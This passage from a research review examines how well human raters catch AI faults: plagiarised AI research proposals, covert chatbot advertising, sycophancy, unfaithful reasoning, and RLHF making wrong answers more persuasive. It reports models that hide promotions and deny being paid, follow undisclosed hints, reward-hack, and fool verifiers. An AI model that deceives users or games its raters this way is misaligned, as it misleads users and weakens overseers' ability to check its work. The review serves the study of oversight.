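
One skill score per model is also too simple. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that, among 1.8 million votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Voters seem to compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If so, they may be more likely to notice a wrong date when two answers are otherwise nearly identical, and a coefficient estimated from all pairs would understate this.

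Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists of answers from ResearchQA without changing the text, then asked four AI judges to choose between the damaged answers and their rivals. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles, which are visible in the list, made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, which a reader would normally have to click to discover, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two of the four judges. The judges could not open the links, but human voters can, so making the same swap in answers shown to people would measure how often a bad link changes a vote. Asking voters afterwards which links they had opened would help separate those who never checked from those who checked and did not mind.

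## Whether raters notice undisclosed dependence on inputs

Raters can check a citation by opening the link, but they usually have no link to open when an answer relies on a copied paper, a sponsor or the user's opinion without disclosing it. How often they notice varies with the kind of dependence and with what researchers ask them to look for.

### Copied research ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si and co-authors asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to review research proposals without telling them which ones a language model had written. The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, generated new proposals with the program Si's team had used, but told 13 NLP experts to presume that the proposals were plagiarised and to search for the sources.

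The program collects published papers on a topic, has Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate hundreds of ideas, expands the more distinct ones into full proposals and ranks these in a tournament. It then searches for similar papers and discards any proposal that looks too close to one, which removes only about 1%. Gupta and Pruthi generated five proposals on each of 12 topics, and the experts examined three per topic, 36 in all. Two experts also examined 14 documents that other researchers had published as examples of AI research. Four were proposals from Si and co-authors, and ten were papers by a system called The AI Scientist.

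The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one copy of methods in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check each claim.

Source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors for another six, and counting those would raise the share to 36%. The published counts also imply that source authors lowered six other scores to 3 or below, so they upheld 12 of the 18 claims they checked. At that rate, they would have upheld four of the six unchecked claims, for a total of 16 documents (32%).

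The experts were told to presume plagiarism, so it is unsurprising that a third of the checked claims failed. The study included no human proposals, so it has no false-alarm rate. Experts who searched equally hard for the sources of 50 human proposals would probably have found some overlaps too. The source authors aren't neutral either, since they may be quick to recognise their own method in someone else's work. But the experts had limited time and must have missed some sources, so Gupta and Pruthi regard their figures as a lower bound.

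The two studies gave raters different tasks and different information. A reviewer who scores novelty only has to decide whether the idea seems new, and can reasonably give a high score if she can't recall anything like it. An expert who claims plagiarism has to search for the source paper and name it, so other people can check the claim. Gupta and Pruthi's experts also knew that every document came from an AI, while Si and co-authors' reviewers saw an unlabelled mixture of AI and human work.

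Most of the documents were also different, except for the four published examples. Source authors confirmed a score of 5 for one of these and 4 for another. The one that scored 5 proposes a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It follows a 2023 paper step by step but renames the parts, calling the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". According to Gupta and Pruthi, Si and co-authors' reviewers did not identify the copying.

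This is good evidence that a high novelty rating doesn't rule out plagiarism, but weaker evidence about how much telling raters to search for sources improves detection. To measure that, researchers could give the same mixture of original and copied proposals to two randomly chosen groups, and ask one to rate novelty and the other to find sources.

Gupta and Pruthi built a set of proposals with known sources, but used it to test software. They had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 published papers as new proposals. The table shows how many each tool identified as copies.

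| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the proposal and the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches an academic database for similar papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copied proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. GPT-4o wrote the disguised versions, which probably helped it recognise them. All the figures are catch rates on copied proposals, without false-alarm rates.

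If a model recognises a copy 89% of the time when it has the source, Claude's catch rate of 51.3% implies that its search found the right paper about 58% of the time. For GPT-4o the estimate is 77%. Finding the source is therefore harder than recognising a copy of it, much as in the theoretical example of an overseer who never opens the copied book. Human reviewers probably have the same difficulty, although nobody has tested them on these proposals with and without the source.

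Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an answer depends on sources it barely uses. In 2021 Kalpesh Krishna and co-authors studied a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and then wrote long answers to questions. They replaced the retrieved passages with random ones and asked people to compare the new answers with the originals. People showed little preference for the answers written with relevant passages. Automatic scores hardly changed either, so people were probably not overlooking a large difference in quality. This suggests that the system mostly ignored what it retrieved. A reader who saw the retrieved passages listed under an answer could not have known this.

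### Advertisements inside answers

People often fail to recognise advertisements even when no AI is involved. *Commercialized Generative AI* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2023) cites a study in which fewer than 2% of German search users could reliably tell advertisements from ordinary results. It also cites research suggesting that about 90% of consumers cannot distinguish native advertising, which imitates the articles around it, from unpaid content. A chatbot can blend advertising and unpaid content even more closely by mentioning a product mid-sentence.

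*A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2024) tested whether people notice undisclosed advertising in 100 answers to everyday queries, such as what to watch or how to make a chocolate cake. The researchers had GPT-4 and You Chat, a search assistant, work brand names into the answers. At least five people rated each answer for informativeness and coherence on a six-point scale. The raters could also leave comments, and they did not know that the study was about advertising.

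Of the 175 participants, 60 (34%) mentioned advertising in their comments. More may have noticed it but not thought it worth mentioning, since nobody had asked them about advertisements. However, the share of advertisements noticed may well be below 34%, because participants had several chances to spot one. Each of the 100 answers received at least five ratings, so participants must have rated about three answers each on average.

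The researchers then revealed that the answers contained advertising and asked for new ratings. No average for either system fell by more than 0.2 points. GPT-4's answers to general queries, for example, went from 5.0 to 4.9 for informativeness and from 5.2 to 5.1 for coherence. These small changes don't show that participants were indifferent to the advertising, since a text is just as coherent after the reader learns that someone paid for part of it, and participants may also have wanted to be consistent with their first ratings. Some of them called the practice insidious, while others had no objection to it.

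Crude advertising was easier to notice. One answer about organising a dinner party named around ten brands, from greeting cards to lighting, and several people complained about the brands before the disclosure. One person said the answer was obviously sponsored and that they would not trust it.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people use a working chatbot instead of reading prepared answers. Their system guessed each user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product at random from a list and told the model to work it subtly into the reply. The 179 participants did tasks such as writing stories, making meal plans and drafting cover letters, without knowing that the study was about advertising. Some got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got ones with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply.

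Between 67% and 88% of the participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed the chatbot chose them because they were popular, which is a sensible guess because a chatbot without advertisers also recommends well-known services. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. Tang and colleagues at one point say these participants noticed no advertisements, but the question was about the link, and a participant could miss the link and still recognise an advertisement in the text.

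GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements got higher ratings from its users for being credible, helpful, convincing and relevant than any other version, including GPT-4o without advertisements. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every scale. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references, which may explain part of the gain in credibility. Irrelevant citations seemed to win votes on Search Arena in a similar way. However, each version had only about 30 users, and the advertisements didn't help GPT-3.5 in the same way. An AI judge gave answers from a smaller GPT-4o model lower scores in every category when they contained advertisements.

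Once they suspected advertising, roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about it or told it to stop, while only three or four clicked the "Sponsored" link. One user asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Such a denial is poor evidence, because a model instructed to promote a product may not disclose this when asked.

#### A shop with random sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because they selected these books at random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, so any tendency to choose them more than 20% of the time came from the promotion.

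Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others used a chatbot, with one of four kinds of promotion:

- It placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally.
- It tried to persuade people to choose them.
- It did the same, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- It tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so.

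The researchers asked participants afterwards whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
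| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With open persuasion and no labels, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most participants therefore did not notice the bias, but those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was pushing.

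Some people will report bias whatever the system does. The published figures imply that about 10% did so when the chatbot only placed sponsored books first. Using this as a rough false-alarm rate gives a d' of about 0.54 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. Both are well below the 1.13 for the teaching experts who checked an AI judge's scores. The 10% may be too high for a false-alarm rate, because placing sponsored books first is also a bias and a few people may have spotted it.

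The labels reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the detection score was still only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some participants saw the labels but did not count open sponsorship as bias. If so, the question about bias was a poor way to measure awareness of the promotion, and the score understates how many people knew about it.

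Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page. But every chatbot promoted sponsored books in some way, so this comparison doesn't show whether promotion raised or lowered satisfaction. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, and 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in each persuasion group and by 1.2 points, not a significant change, in the search group. So about one in seven of the people who had kept a book under persuasion changed their minds after this disclosure. The rest apparently still wanted the book, and many of them may have made a good choice, since the sponsored books were selected at random.

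The three user studies count different things as noticing, so their percentages do not measure the same ability.

| Study | What counted as noticing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zelch and colleagues | Mentioned advertising in a comment without being asked | 34% |
| Tang and colleagues | Said they had noticed the "Sponsored" link | about 50% |
| Salvi and colleagues, open persuasion | Reported bias when asked | 22% |
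| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Reported bias when asked | 15% |

Brand names that have little to do with the question stand out, which may be why a third of the participants in the first study commented on them unprompted. By contrast, a bookshop assistant that recommends books looks normal. The most effective advertisements will probably also fit their context, since advertisers prefer to reach people who already want that kind of product.

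### Answers that follow the user's opinion

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and co-authors analysed preference votes and found that answers were more likely to win if they matched the user's stated views. They also found that models gave warmer feedback on a text when the user said she had written or liked it. The votes indicate that people prefer agreement, but not whether they notice that an answer would have been different for someone else.

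*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how much an assistant depended on the user's views and how people rated it. The study compared a baseline version of GPT-5.4-mini, without hidden instructions of this kind, with three versions that had them. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to be supportive and to express any disagreement very gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version was told to agree with the user even if that made it less accurate.

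Automatic tests confirmed that the versions behaved differently. One set used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,591 of these conflicts, the researchers also had the other side's account. The hard-sycophantic version cleared both sides in 63% of these conflicts, the baseline in 25% and the objective version in 19%. Some conflicts may be nobody's fault, but that can't explain the gap between the versions. When a version clears both sides, each person sees only their own answer, which doesn't show that the other side would also be cleared.

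In another test, a user pushed a false answer over several turns. The objective version still gave the right answer at the end in 81.9% of cases, the baseline in 59.6%, the soft version in 44.7% and the hard version in 8.7%. On knowledge questions without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.3%, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable.

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to the four versions and had them discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic versions' ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline's.

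Participants apparently trusted the hard-sycophantic assistant no less than the baseline, which suggests they didn't recognise that it would agree with anything. But they had little chance to find out, because the discussions lasted an average of 3.4 exchanges and a person who never argues against her own view won't see the assistant switch sides to follow her. Naveed and Fain also didn't ask participants whether they thought the assistant would have told someone else the opposite.

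The study shows that an assistant can depend far more on the user's views without losing any approval. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the objective version may have scored lower because it sounded colder, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge. The ratings also don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions have no agreed right answer and the accuracy figures come from other tasks.

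In a second experiment, 198 people each drafted two emails, discussed each draft with the assistant and then revised it. Earlier automatic tests on other texts had compared feedback with and without the user saying she really liked the text. Where there was a clear difference, the baseline was more positive 95% of the time when she said so, and even the objective version was more positive 65% of the time. Participants saw only one set of comments, so they couldn't tell how much the praise depended on their own opinion of the draft. This seems to have done them little harm, since an AI grader that did not know which version anyone had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Complaining about headphones and noisy neighbours may be too easy a task for poor feedback to matter.

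#### Do sycophantic answers seem objective?

People may like agreement and still recognise it as flattery. Cheng and co-authors looked for signs of this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by having a language model count how many of the participants' written reflections described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. Such descriptions appeared in 7% of the reflections on sycophantic AI and 8% of those on non-sycophantic AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

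If most participants had seen through the sycophancy, they would probably have praised the AI's objectivity much less often. But over 90% of the reflections in both groups did not mention objectivity, and someone who writes only that the AI was kind may still think it was biased. Asking participants directly whether it was biased would be more informative. In 2025 experiments on political conversations, Steve Rathje and co-authors found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also became more extreme and more certain in their views, as Naveed and Fain report.

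Both kinds of chatbot in that study were one-sided by design, so a perfect judge would have called both biased. People seem to judge bias partly by how much an answer differs from their own opinion. A sycophantic answer matches the user's opinion, which makes the sycophancy particularly hard for that user to detect. A rater who does not share the user's opinion may do better. Companies often have third parties rate conversations, and these raters could be more alert to agreement than users, but they still see only one answer.

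Much the same happens with biased writing assistants, which suggest the next words as a person types. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and co-authors, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers in a later opinion survey leaned towards that side. Most of them did not notice the slant. In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and co-authors, warning people about the bias did not stop it from shifting their attitudes.

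The assistant's suggestions here depend on an instruction from whoever set it up, not on the user's opinion, so a user who disagrees with the slant has some chance of noticing it. However, each suggestion is only a few words long. A writer can judge whether it fits her sentence, but the slant lies in which suggestions appear over the whole post, and she never sees the ones a neutral assistant would have offered.

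### Whether people can follow a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If this text showed what the answer depended on, a rater could look there for the sponsor or the user's opinion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

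The researchers made gold labels for influence by removing sentences from reasoning texts. For example, to test whether sentence 3 of a ten-sentence text influenced sentence 10, they gave the model sentences 1, 2 and 4 to 9 and had it write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the old sentence 10, sentence 3 counted as a cause. They turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words so that only the removal could change the result. Another model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, counting scores of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change.

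The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 school mathematics problems that both solved correctly. Each of the 50 test questions showed the reasoning up to a marked sentence, highlighted four earlier sentences, and asked which one would change the marked sentence if removed. Participants also saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote after the removal. All 80 participants had university degrees, and the better-performing half earned a bonus.

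Raters were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. Those with a science or engineering background did no better than others, nor did frequent AI users, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

Majority votes weren't much better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right 10 times (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. The result is not clearly better than guessing, which would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

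Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The below-chance score suggests that participants followed a plausible story to the wrong sentence. But each model had only about 25 questions, and the analysis allowed for variation between participants but not between questions. A few questions with a very tempting wrong answer could therefore account for much of the difference between the models.

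In one test question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer is a remark that amounts to "let me take this step by step", because the model starts its next sentence differently when that remark is removed. Most readers would presumably pick the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem. The model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres without that sentence, presumably because the figures are also in the problem itself.

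A sentence can therefore count as a cause because it affects what the model mentions next, even if the final answer would be the same without it. A sentence that contains the crucial figure may not count, because the figure also appears elsewhere. Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should not take reasoning texts at face value, and their results support that. The results don't show that people would fail to identify the fact on which a conclusion rests. Testing that would require removing a sentence and checking whether the model's answer changes, but the problems in this study were mostly too easy for such a test.

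Undisclosed dependence is mainly a matter of what a model's reasoning leaves out. Miles Turpin and co-authors in 2023 and Yanda Chen and co-authors in 2025 added hints to questions, such as a remark that some authority favours a certain option, and compared the model's answers with and without the hint. Models often changed their answer to follow the hint without mentioning it in their chain of reasoning. Even a perfect reader could not find the hint's influence in the text, because the model justifies the hinted answer on other grounds.

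### Searching for a source or asking twice

A rater with a search tool has a fair chance of exposing copied work. Once she finds the source, she can compare the two texts, and others can check her claim. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the source may use different terms or may not be online. Someone who controls the system could also remove the suspected source from its database and see whether the output changes, but this test doesn't work if the model memorised the source during training.

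Searching helps raters less in detecting undisclosed advertisements. It can reveal that a recommended hotel has terrible reviews, or that a company has announced a deal with the chatbot's owner. But if the hotel is decent, an unpaid assistant might have recommended it in exactly the same words. The clear test is to compare responses with and without the instruction to promote the hotel, and only the operator or an auditor with access can produce both.

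An auditor who could randomly assign the bookshop chatbot's shoppers to open persuasion or neutral placement could test for its influence without relying on anyone to notice it. With only about 32 shoppers in each group, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in what they chose, even though 78% of the shoppers under open persuasion reported no bias. Outsiders can count how often a chatbot recommends a brand, but without a version that has no sponsors, they can't tell whether the brand is paying or just popular.

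Users can test for sycophancy themselves, because they control the input that the answer may depend on. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant took her side in a quarrel just because she was the one describing it can start a new conversation and describe the quarrel from the other person's side. She has to keep the facts the same, switch off any memory of earlier conversations and repeat both versions a few times. A paid rater could do the same if the rating page allowed it, but most rating tasks only ask her to judge a finished conversation.

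Hints and instructions that the user never sees are the hardest case. They may come from a web page the assistant read, a file in a shared folder or the company that runs the assistant. A rater who has the full input can delete a suspicious line and run the request again, but she has to suspect the right line first. If there are 200 lines and she has no idea which one matters, testing each one ten times takes 2,000 runs. This still misses an influence that either of two lines can produce on its own, because deleting one leaves the other in place.

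## Whether training on ratings makes errors harder to catch

When developers train a model on ratings, the faults that raters overlook may become more common. Suppose raters accept 20% of a model's clumsy wrong answers and 60% of its well-argued ones, and the model produces equal numbers of each. Raters then accept 40% of the wrong answers overall. If training on approval makes 90% of the wrong answers well argued, raters accept 56% of them, even though they are as careful as before. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the theory of raters who see only part of what happened predicts something similar. But training on approval can also make a model more accurate, because right answers are usually easier to defend, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

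Misleading ratings can also damage a reward model without developers noticing. Wu corrupted some of the preference labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the models' score on the standard accuracy test. With half of the labels corrupted, picking outputs by their reward was no better than picking at random, but the scores of the chosen outputs kept rising, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who watched only those scores.

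### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They had human raters judge outputs from two small 2023 models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, before and after RLHF.

On the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test inputs. Each task had 250 questions. Raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct verdicts.

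These raters were probably better than average. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the first task and 20 for the second, then dropped those who did badly in a training phase, including some who simply agreed with the model.

The researchers used three different rewards. For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, so the programming experiment did not train on actual ratings. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

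| Task and reward | Wrong-acceptance rate before | Wrong-acceptance rate after | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The abstract gives the rise in the first row as "24.1%", which is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted 59% more of the wrong answers. Overall, 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance.

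The wrong-acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison. This keeps the two versions comparable, but each increase has a margin of error of about 13 points. The true increase for programs, for example, could be as small as 5 points or as large as 32.

Raters might simply have become more inclined to accept everything. The study's other figures allow a rough check, because the researchers also report how much overall approval rose: by 6.0 points, 9.4 points and 14.3 points in the order of the table. An extra acceptance of a wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while an extra acceptance of a right output raises approval and lowers the error rate. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, which is nearly true here, then

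extra wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

extra right outputs accepted = (rise in approval − rise in error rate) / 2

Once models were trained on ratings, raters accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 judged and no more right ones. For passage questions, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one with the Chatbot Arena reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones with the other reward. If raters had just become more willing to accept outputs, both numbers would have risen, so they seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

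The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two passage experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF).

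When the raters explained their verdicts, they described errors that had become less visible after RLHF. Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more coherent, and the evidence looked relevant even when the model had invented it. The faulty programs had fewer obvious mistakes and were harder to read, so raters relied on a few test inputs, which the programs often handled correctly.

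Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for true correctness instead of approval and tested them on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that whether reinforcement learning produces convincing errors depends on what it rewards.

### Faults in the experiment

Other researchers took the study as evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff*, a 2025 paper on how rewards shape language models, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of a flawed reward leading to a worse style of behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and found serious faults in the training. They published their findings on ICLR's blog track in 2026 as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

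The training program cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. A model that guessed on these and answered the rest perfectly would be right about 56% or 57% of the time, unless the wording of the options hinted at the answer. RLHF could therefore improve the model's accuracy very little, although it could still improve its arguments a great deal.

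The reward model had even less information, because its input included the question, the two options and the argument but none of the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before RLHF, the model already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

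Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. In this corrected setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%, a pattern known as reward hacking.

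According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, since people who evaluate outputs in practice also face such limits. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions these features of the design. A table in the paper omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of the passage. Readers could hardly have learned of the problem from the table.

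The reply is partly convincing for the reward model, because real raters often lack the time to read 5,000 tokens. But the raters in this study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgement it was supposed to predict. The reply is even weaker for the shortened passages given to the model being trained, because a developer who wants right answers wouldn't withhold the text needed to find them.

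The critique reports a rerun of only one of the three experiments, does not repeat the human study, and does not isolate the cause of the reward hacking. In a run that kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes but again cut the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the request to reason first may therefore have been enough to remove it, although the critique's summary blames the hacking entirely on the missing text. The critique attributes the lack of further tests to a tight computing budget, since each run took about three days on eight high-end processors.

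Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as absent if accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But a model can stay at 50% accuracy while it learns to argue more persuasively for its wrong answers. Even the model that reached 72% accuracy was wrong on 28% of the questions, and finding out whether those errors had become more or less convincing would require showing them to people.

The evidence of a fault is weaker for programs. The training code cut off the end of roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, which is one of the changes raters noticed. Nobody has rerun this experiment without the limits, so how much they contributed to the 18-point rise is unknown.

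### What still stands

Raters accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers and about 30% of the faulty programs before any RLHF, so faults in the RLHF stage cannot have caused those mistakes. We can't infer from these rates how often people accept a current model's errors, which are rarer and probably different in kind. But the raters were selected and motivated, and they had the passage or could run the code.

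The human measurements after RLHF also remain valid. Raters accepted more errors from the trained models, so optimising a small model for approval can make its wrong outputs more convincing, at least when the model has little chance of being right. That situation also occurs outside the laboratory, for example when a user asks about a document that the model failed to open. It is still unclear whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the model and the reward model have adequate information, and how large the effect would be. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released products trained on user feedback. They object to treating this experiment as a measure of what ordinary training on paid raters' judgements does.

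### Evidence from other models

More recent papers mostly measure how much misleading text models produce rather than whether people catch it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a test about product recommendations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). More misleading text gives raters more to catch, but the share they catch could stay the same.

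The research on sycophancy has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational, without a clean separation of causes. Comparing models with the same starting weights but different later training is closer to an experiment, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports two such comparisons with opposite results. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer training on top, and it agreed sycophantically about one-tenth as often. When other developers trained Mistral-7B directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, to make Zephyr-7B, sycophancy increased 3.6-fold.

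Further training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. We can't tell from the Llama comparison which part of Meta's new training caused the difference, and all four models are well behind today's best. Neither comparison involved human raters, so neither tested whether the remaining sycophancy became easier or harder to notice.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Errors can also become harder to catch when a model isn't rewarded for raters' approval. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family that was trained on primary-school maths problems and rewarded only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

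The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, half of them correct. Raters had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Across 15,983 judgements, they were less accurate and slower on solutions from the trained model than on solutions from the starting model, and the drop was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, says raters made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

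Part of the decline in accuracy may be due to the time limit, since a long solution is hard to finish reading in 45 seconds. More time might reduce the decline for solutions that are merely long, but it would help less with unintelligible ones. The accuracy figures also don't show how much of the decline came from raters missing errors and how much from raters rejecting sound solutions.

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between two models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that estimates whether each one is right. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for a right solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for a wrong solution that does so. Each round starts by training a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against it. A solution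 format is fully checkable if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

Real models only approximate these conditions. Still, over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. Human raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems than that model.

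The method's success depended on the verifier's size. In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Every version also needed known correct answers, which are easy to supply for school maths but not for a legal opinion or a medical summary.

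The abstract also reports that raters became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. That result comes from a pilot with only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected it. The pilot also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether right or wrong, which is the case closest to the approval hypothesis. In that test, raters' accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, but with so few raters seeing the rounds in order, this is little evidence either way.

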